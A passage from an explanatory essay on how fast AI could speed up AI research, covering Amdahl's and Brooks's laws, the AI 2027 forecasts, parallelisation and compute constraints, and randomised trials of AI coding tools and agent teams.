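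Over 1,000 attempts, the first nine of reliability leaves 100 failures, the second leaves 10 and the third leaves 1. By Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, a product that needs five nines is 20% done at the first, though someone counting failures would think it was 90% done. Karpathy recalled a nearly perfect ride in a self-driving car around 2014, but at the time of the interview, more than a decade later, such cars still served only some cities. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years.

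That is one engineer's impression of one product, and he was clearly unsure of the number. The rule also describes the work required, not the time, so a company that doubles its staff and computing power may reach the next nine in less time than the last one took.

Karpathy used the comparison to support his view that agents able to do an employee's job were about a decade away. He thought important software resembles driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Agents have since rapidly taken on much more programming, including, by Anthropic's account, most of its own production code. But that share measures how much code agents write, not how often it is wrong. Programmers can also test code and throw away a bad version before anyone uses it, whereas a car's mistake on the road can't be undone. Agents can therefore be useful in programming even if they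 are far less reliable than a car needs to be.

Fast progress on longer tasks is also compatible with the march of nines. Suppose an agent has the same small chance q of making a fatal error at every step. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is then about

0.69 / q

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time (two nines) has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. With three nines, the task can be about 690 steps long. Each additional nine takes the same amount of work and makes the tasks ten times longer. Progress would look exponential to someone measuring task length, but slow to someone waiting for an agent that almost never fails. Both impressions can be accurate, though the calculation is only a rough guide because real agents can notice and correct some of their errors.

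### Which causes apply to AI workers

Some investors believe that AI has already removed the limits in these records. In *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, a commentary for Fortune, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) claim that AI "repeals" Brooks's law. They argue that AI companies improve their models by adding computing power and data, so small teams can turn large investments into better products without the coordination that Brooks described. As evidence, they cite internal data in which the larger AI companies have nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies.

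Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose AI investments include OpenAI and Cursor, two of the article's three success stories. The article also concludes that returns will go to those who can deploy capital quickly, which is what his firm does. The argument also has weaknesses, since revenue per employee reflects prices and demand as well as productivity, and it doesn't show what happens when a company adds people to a late project. Brooks himself recommended small teams, and a company that buys chips instead of hiring programmers has avoided the situation he described.

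Whether Brooks's law applies to teams of AI agents depends on what caused each pattern in the human records. Of these causes, the need to train new team members weakens most, because copies of a model share the same skills and a developer can give a new copy everything another agent has read and done so far, provided the model can process that much text at once. A human recruit cannot get a colleague's knowledge this way. But the copies stop sharing context as soon as they start on different tasks, and each then has to learn what the others have changed.

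Gote's finding about other people's code may apply more widely to agents than to people. A programmer returning to her own code remembers some of her reasons for writing it as she did. An agent that starts a new session without notes remembers none, so all the code is in effect someone else's. Agents read much faster than people, which reduces this disadvantage, and good notes would reduce it further.

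The gains that Sornette's group found might not carry over to AI agents either. The group proposed two explanations. One was that developers' contributions prompt further contributions from others, which could also happen among agents. The other was that a few people do most of the work in open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Copies of the same model differ much less than people do, so a larger group of copies is unlikely to include an exceptional programmer. Developers can get a similar benefit by having many copies attempt the same task and keeping the best result, but only if they can reliably recognise it.

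Dependencies between the parts of a system are the cause of overruns least affected by who does the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these dependencies produce the heavy tail of overruns, because a fault in one component can force changes in connected components, and then in others. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can cause very large overruns. Agents could make each repair faster and cheaper, but if the components are just as interdependent, a fault will still spread to as many of them. Dependencies also cause losses when many workers act at once. Some forecasters represent this loss with a single number, the parallelisation penalty, which researchers have begun to measure in experiments with teams of agents.

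## Models of serial work, coordination and scarce compute

Poor coordination could slow a laboratory full of AI systems doing research. So could steps that have to wait for people or earlier results, or a lack of additional computing power for experiments. Forecasters write these limits as equations to calculate how much faster research would go. The equations are short, but their inputs are hard to find, and few come from measurements.

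### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

Suppose AI systems do 90% of the work of AI research 50 times as fast as people do, while the other 10% takes as long as before. By Amdahl's formula, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5

If the 90% took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 10.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes far larger speed-ups on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines an early milestone, the superhuman coder, as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human research engineer. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do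 the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. After that comes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at that job than any person.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the programmer and blogger Steve Newman lists the scenario's median estimates of how long each step would take human researchers with no extra computing power, and of how much AI would speed up the work. The table's last column applies Amdahl's formula to those speed-ups.

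| Milestone | Speed-up once AI reaches it | Years for people to reach the next milestone | Most work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 3.4 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | 0.05% |

At these speeds, 117 years of human research would take less than two years. But if 10% of the work stayed at human speed, the overall speed-up could not exceed tenfold, and the same research would take at least 11.7 years.

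Newman expected some of the work to stay slow. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and he thought some of these activities would be much harder to automate than others. The forecasters behind the scenario had already answered a version of this objection. They imagined an AI that was excellent at choosing experiments but couldn't help carry them out. Carrying them out took half of the researchers' time, so Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, but progress could more than double if the experiments were much better chosen. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas research consists of many activities, and a gain in one can't always make up for a delay in another.

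A commenter on Newman's post had a stronger reply. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best person at every part of the job, and faster, so no part is left at human speed. In Newman's example, AI was little help with 10 of 200 activities. Those 10 made up 1% of the work, which limited the speed-up to a factor of 100. If AI systems were only as good as people at those 10 activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit would be 3,000.

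Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had mostly depended on misreading the milestones, but he still thought the authors had allowed too little time to reach them. He argued that 1.5 to 10 years of unaided human work is too short an estimate for getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, if the researcher has to master every activity that goes into a better model.

Amdahl's law therefore matters most before full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar point with a model of economic growth. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, growth slows down, however productive the automated tasks become. In Amdahl's formula, halving the human share doubles the maximum speed-up. A laboratory that halves this share once a year can therefore only double its maximum speed-up each year, even if its agents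 improve much faster.

Newman also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that work takes longer than expected even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. One of the scenario's authors agreed that their method resembled planning and probably shared its bias towards optimism. Another gave the point little weight. His median date for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so adding a delay to his earlier forecast would have made it worse. The commenter who had relied on the definitions pointed out that unexpected difficulties would lengthen the human estimates without changing the speed-up. If every estimate in the table doubled, the two years would become four.

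The heavy tail of overruns in IT projects supports a mild version of Hofstadter's law. It is a better reason to raise the chance of a very long delay than to add a fixed number of years to the median forecast.

### The parallelisation penalty

Forecasters usually represent the loss when many researchers work at once with an exponent:

speed of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

The parallelisation penalty is the amount by which λ, the exponent on the number of workers in Jones's equation, falls short of 1. If λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many workers makes progress about 4.8 times as fast (50^0.4). Making the original workers 50 times faster would make progress 50 times as fast, provided that nothing else held them back. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how fast AI researchers think, as well as on how many there are.

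No one has measured λ for large teams of AI researchers. Some forecasters treat 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value. The fit to the chess program Stockfish gave 0.39, though the input in that case was mostly computation. Gote's results for teams of open-source volunteers correspond to values between 0.49 and 0.64.

A single exponent may also be the wrong way to model added workers, because it implies that an extra worker always helps a little. In Liang's model of people who direct agents, splitting a job among more people saves time until the added coordination cancels the gain. If each job has the team size that finishes it fastest, calendar time grows with the square root of the job's size, so a job four times as large takes twice as long. Adding people beyond that team size slows the work, as Brooks's law predicts for late projects.

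### Slow corporations

Few people have a reliable intuition about 200,000 tireless researchers, but many have worked in an organisation with too few people and too little time. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use the familiar situation to reason about the strange one. They describe three imaginary AI companies with equal amounts of computation:

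| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading company | All world class |
| Specialised chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. It has few chips because they run for all 50 years.

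Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp in time and staff is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should also work at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why the present amount of labour is special.

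The guess of 20 already assumes large losses. Greenblatt chose the staff numbers so that λ could be 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and only 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. At 0.3, a workforce 50 times as large counts as 3.2 times the labour. The 50-fold gain in speed raises that to 160 times, before any allowance for better staff. A speed-up of 20 is an eighth of that, so the guess implies that scarce computing power would cancel most of the gain.

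Greenblatt and Lifland also consider why the comparison might not be symmetrical. People take time to start a job, so one week is probably worth less than a fiftieth of a year. A company also hires staff and buys chips in proportions that suit each other, as a farmer does with land and water. Losing 99% of the water would ruin a wheat crop, but having 100 times as much would hardly increase it. Greenblatt doubts that these proportions matter much for AI, because the computing power used in research had grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012 and both staff and chips were still useful.

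A commenter on the post's 2025 LessWrong version objects that total computing power is the wrong measure. Leading models grew over the same period, so the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of those models didn't grow with computing power. If researchers learn mainly from such experiments, the history since 2012 doesn't show that extra labour would remain useful when experiments are scarce.

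The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. It can't establish the size of the speed-up, because both 10 and 20 start as guesses about a company that has never existed. Much of the disagreement is about how much of research has to be done in sequence. If progress requires a long series of discoveries that each depend on the one before, 200,000 researchers will have little to do at any moment. If there are many independent routes, they can pursue them all and won't have to wait for the slow ones.

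### A ceiling on useful researchers

In a model that raises the number of researchers to a power λ, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.4, a million times as many researchers speed up progress by about 250 times, and a billion times as many by about 4,000. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with any number of today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

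Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, the means of dividing research among many workers and recombining their results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model,

useful research input = the smaller of R and P

where R is the research input a laboratory has and P is the amount its parallelisation technology can use. If the technology can use 10,000 agents, a million agents achieve no more than 10,000 would. Better technology raises the ceiling, but developing it is itself research and faces the same limits.

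What happens after AI takes over all research depends on how quickly P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as research input, the ceiling doesn't matter and the usual models hold.
- If P grows more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

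In Trammell's model too, progress doesn't accelerate indefinitely if the returns to research, r, are below 1. But an r above 1 isn't enough to show that it will in this model, because estimates of r come from a period when laboratories were short of researchers and had not yet reached the ceiling.

Since copies of a model need no training to join a project, Trammell thinks P could jump when AI takes over the work. He also thinks each AI researcher could become more capable, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

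According to Forethought, the two main obstacles to a rapid take-off are fixed computing power and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. If a training run takes three months, a laboratory can train at most four generations in sequence in a year, however many researchers it has.

Trammell doesn't estimate how fast P has grown or will grow, but he proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The fixed period would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But NanoGPT is small and has a clear measure of success, so the ceiling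 found there would probably be too high for research that needs long training runs.

### When labour is plentiful and compute is not

Economists have a standard equation for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, a simple version is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and F is the research effort that K and L produce together. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration.

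Suppose σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. If computing power stays at 1, the equation becomes

F = 1 / (½ + ½/L)

Ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the effort, a hundred times gives 1.98, and unlimited labour gives exactly 2. This is Amdahl's formula for a job of which half can be sped up, with fixed computing power acting as the other half. The result is very different when σ is larger:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
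|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace labour with computing will buy much more of it per employee. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of computing to staff when relative prices change by 1%. The longest data series runs from 2014 to 2024.

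They got opposite results from two measures of K. When they measured K as total computing power for research, σ was 2.58, which means labour could largely replace computing power. Computing power had become much cheaper while wages had changed little, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Leading AI models had grown so much that each full-size experiment had become more expensive relative to a researcher's salary, yet the companies hadn't replaced experiments with staff.

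Random error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The standard errors, which include Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data, were 0.68 and 0.30. The answers differ because Whitfill and Wu used a different assumption for each about what researchers need as models get larger. They leaned towards the second answer because experiments on small models may not show what works in large ones, but they changed their views only modestly.

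Whitfill and Wu were right to be cautious, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research. They estimated it by multiplying their estimates of training computation by a fixed ratio, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant by construction, so the second estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers and prices. One reader also calculated that the method implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI, which actually spent at least $1 billion in 2024. This error would not affect σ if it stayed proportional over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

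A low σ would seriously hinder rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, though there are ways around it. More efficient software can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and AI researchers. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many of both, K and L double together and the ceiling rises with them. This works only as long as researchers can learn from models of a fixed level of ability. If they have to test ideas on ever more capable models, the extra compute those models need offsets the efficiency gains.

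AI researchers might also choose better experiments. In the comments on Newman's post, the defender of AI 2027's speed-ups guessed that a company's best researchers get about 10 times as much from the same computing power as its median researchers, and that a far better AI might get 100 times as much as the best researchers. In the example with σ = 0.5, doubling the value of every experiment raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.

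### Whether present feedback loops sustain themselves

Forecasters can avoid choosing a production function if they can measure how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people, chips or data from outside. Their condition for this is

r × e × c > 1

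where r is the returns to research, e is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes as training becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

They set r at 1 because training efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They set c at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and the scores of past models, so doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds enough points to double research effort, which is just enough to keep progress going when r is 1.

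Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence on e, so they estimated it roughly by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point. By this calculation, present feedback loops don't sustain themselves, because doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48% and it needs to rise by 100%.

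The margin is thinner than it looks because the 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the average over those points would have been just above the threshold. The result also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements after initial training are included. With research inputs still tripling, r would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported a steep rise in the computing power its research staff use to run coding agents.

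Cunningham and colleagues regard c as the best measured of the three numbers, though its measurement assumes that better algorithms help models of every size equally, which Gundlach's experiments contradict. There is some data for r, because outsiders can estimate the growth of staff and chips. For e, they found scattered test results and surveys of workers' own impressions. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers, and they judged Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments inconclusive. They ask companies to publish their spending on each input, and suggest a cheap survey of research managers on how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

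Even a loop that passed the test could stall. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double, for the reason Amdahl gave. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts of growth because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check. They also think AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at work where success is harder to define.

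### How the AI Futures forecasts have changed

Lifland and Jurkovic had to combine measurements with judgements of a bolder kind to give a date for the superhuman coder. One of their methods extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops to a chosen level. Lifland and Jurkovic used these inputs, among others:

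| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length with 80% success, early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time for task length to double | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement between measured trends of 2.5 to 7.5 months |
| Task length a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Judgement |

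The two forecasters' requirements for task length differ by a factor of 80, but the last row, on whether doublings speed up, can matter more. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, going from 15 minutes to 10 years of working time takes about 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 37 months, which is sooner than Jurkovic's much easier target is reached at the constant rate (45 months). If doublings kept shortening like this, task length would become infinite after 45 months, so any target would be reached by then. METR's data contained only a few recent models that suggested faster doublings.

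The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of short research tasks, then adds time for everything those tasks leave out. Lifland allowed a median of 3 months for handling large, complex codebases and 6 months for working without outside feedback, at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 11 and 18 months. Both also tried to quantify Hofstadter's law by adding time for unforeseen difficulties, with Lifland adding 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7.

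In April 2025, Lifland's median dates for the superhuman coder were 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. In May, after criticism of the model, he moved them to 2029 and 2030. These changes are small compared with his 80% range for the revised second method, which runs from 2026 to 2095. The April medians that also allowed for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

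A later version, the AI Futures Model, gives more weight to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one of the quantities that the model had set by judgement. It tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single chip. A model that reached the best expert's score in half the chip time had a multiplier of 2.

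The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.4. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improvements in taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

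Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive, and their own data support caution. The models rapidly got quicker at reaching a good result, but the final quality of their solutions, regardless of how much chip time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The problems were also designed to give quick feedback and be easy to check. A forecaster who applies the three-month trend to a whole laboratory has to assume that it also holds for experiments that take months and have no agreed score.

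## Experiments with programmers and with teams of agents

Forecasts of automated research depend on how much AI speeds up one person's work and how much each extra agent adds. Researchers can measure both in experiments on short programming tasks. Their results also bear on a forecast Brooks made 40 years ago.

In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Brooks predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as slow computers or a language that makes programmers spell out every detail. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, and Brooks thought the hardest was deciding exactly what to build. A better language makes a payroll program quicker to write, but someone still has to find out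 how the company pays an employee who moves abroad during a tax year.

By Amdahl's law, a tool that removed every accidental difficulty could bring a tenfold gain only if those difficulties took up at least 90% of the work. Brooks believed that earlier advances, such as high-level languages, had already removed most of the accidental work. In 1995 he guessed that the remaining share was half or less, so removing it could bring at most a twofold gain. He acknowledged that this was his opinion and that measurement could settle it.

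The forecast covered a decade that ended long before coding agents arrived, but its reasoning still applies to any tool that only helps people write down what they have decided. It doesn't apply to an AI system that can also make good decisions about what to build, because such a system would shrink the essential part of the work too.

### Early trials and field experiments

In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use a tool, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike on average. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) gave 95 programmers the same task, writing a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The Copilot group therefore took 56% less time, or worked 2.3 times as fast.

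The job had almost no essential difficulty in Brooks's sense, because the researchers had already decided what to build and the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass. The model's training data probably included many similar servers. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a more realistic trial, in which Elise Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a task typical of the company's code. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time.

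Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those who received an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained more. The overall gain was only about a fifth of Peng's, because someone who needs 56% less time per task can do 126% more tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the gain as roughly half of Peng's, but that compares the increase in tasks completed with the reduction in time per task.

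The 26% figure may be too high or too low, because the number of completed tasks is an imprecise measure of work. Developers with an assistant might split the same job into more tasks, which would raise the count without raising productivity.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly deciding whether the developer could use AI on it. Their trial at METR involved 16 developers working on large open-source projects, which averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years and received $150 an hour.

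Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. The developers finished 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed, and the jobs took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for before the project accepted the code.

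The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Their mistake was specific to AI rather than a general weakness at judging time, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains from AI.

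Screen recordings help to explain how a tool that writes code quickly could slow its users down. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. But they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Amdahl's formula leaves out such extra work, but it is easy to add. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, it now takes

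(1 − p) + p/s + o

where o is the time for prompting, waiting and checking. Suppose AI doubles the speed of 40% of the work but adds overhead equal to 30% of the original time. The total is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 1.1, so the job takes 10% longer. These numbers are invented, but they show that a slowdown doesn't require the AI to be slow at anything.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of job they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The last explanation resembles Brooks's essential difficulty, since the AI could write code but lacked the knowledge needed to make it suit the project. The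 study had too little data to establish how much each explanation contributed.

The trial provides little evidence about new programs or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought large gains were possible. The researchers also stopped timing each job once the project had accepted the code, so if AI-written code is harder to change later, the 19% slowdown would not include that extra time. The developers wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, though longer code can also mean more tests or a more complete solution.

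### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools that included agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or younger projects. They completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

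METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One left out any task that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

Such choices can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has that 20-hour job and nine others that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten jobs from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the large job from the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

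The problem already existed in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI, and large open-ended ones that were hard to describe. The problem got worse as the tools improved, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably contributed. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task.

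METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, but has only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing developers and jobs. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the uncorrected data, using assumptions that deliberately favour a large gain. The correction extrapolates only from the jobs that developers did submit, so it could still miss a job like the 20-hour one.

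The newest models in these trials date from around the end of 2025. For later models, METR has relied partly on questionnaires. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Typical answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. The gap may arise because people used AI for tasks that it made quick but that were never very important, such as making a polished display of their data.

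METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to this question than to one about how long the respondent alone would have needed, because several people have to divide and coordinate the work. The answers to the two questions didn't clearly differ, which suggests that respondents didn't consider Brooks's law or answered only roughly. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

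### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Developers | Work | Date of AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 | One small new program | 2022 | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 | Ordinary company work | 2022–2023 | 26% more tasks |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 | One task in Google's code | 2024 | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | Large projects they knew well | Early 2025 | 19% more time |
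| METR's follow-up | 10 returning | Mostly similar projects | Late 2025 | 18% less time |
| METR's follow-up | 47 new | More varied projects | Late 2025 | 4% less time |

The type of work explains more of the pattern than improvements in the models do, since the largest gain came with the oldest tools and the only loss with much newer ones. A programmer starting a small standard program has to write all of it and has no old code to look up. A developer with five years on a project may need only a few lines and know exactly where they go, so the AI can save less time and is more likely to miss context. Cui and colleagues' finding that the least experienced participants gained the most is consistent with this.

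The date of the tools matters more when the work stays similar. METR's returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, which could be the result of better models. But only ten of the 16 developers returned, so a few unusually keen participants could also explain the change.

None of these gains is close to the tenfold improvement that Brooks ruled out. The largest is a factor of 2.3, on work from which the researchers had removed the essential part. But a trial in which a person directs every job can't measure the gain from agents that work alone for hours. A developer who runs five such agents at once may get much more done without finishing any single job sooner.

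### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when several agents do better than one. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent divided the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had both a leader and direct messages between members. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of these setups with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

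The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

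On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, separate agents did about as well as one agent, and centralised teams did worse. On average, teams made almost no difference overall, but there was an 81% relative gain in finance and a 70% loss in planning.

The agents' records show why. To analyse a company merger, one agent can study news about regulation while a second reads official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. None needs the others' results until the end. In Minecraft, making a stone wall takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, put the stone in the right place and craft the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so the first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up effort that the third agent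 needed.

Amdahl's law and Brooks's count of pairs together give a simple picture of this trade-off. Suppose a job takes one agent one unit of time, a share d of it can be divided among n agents, and every pair of agents adds a small cost c. The job then takes

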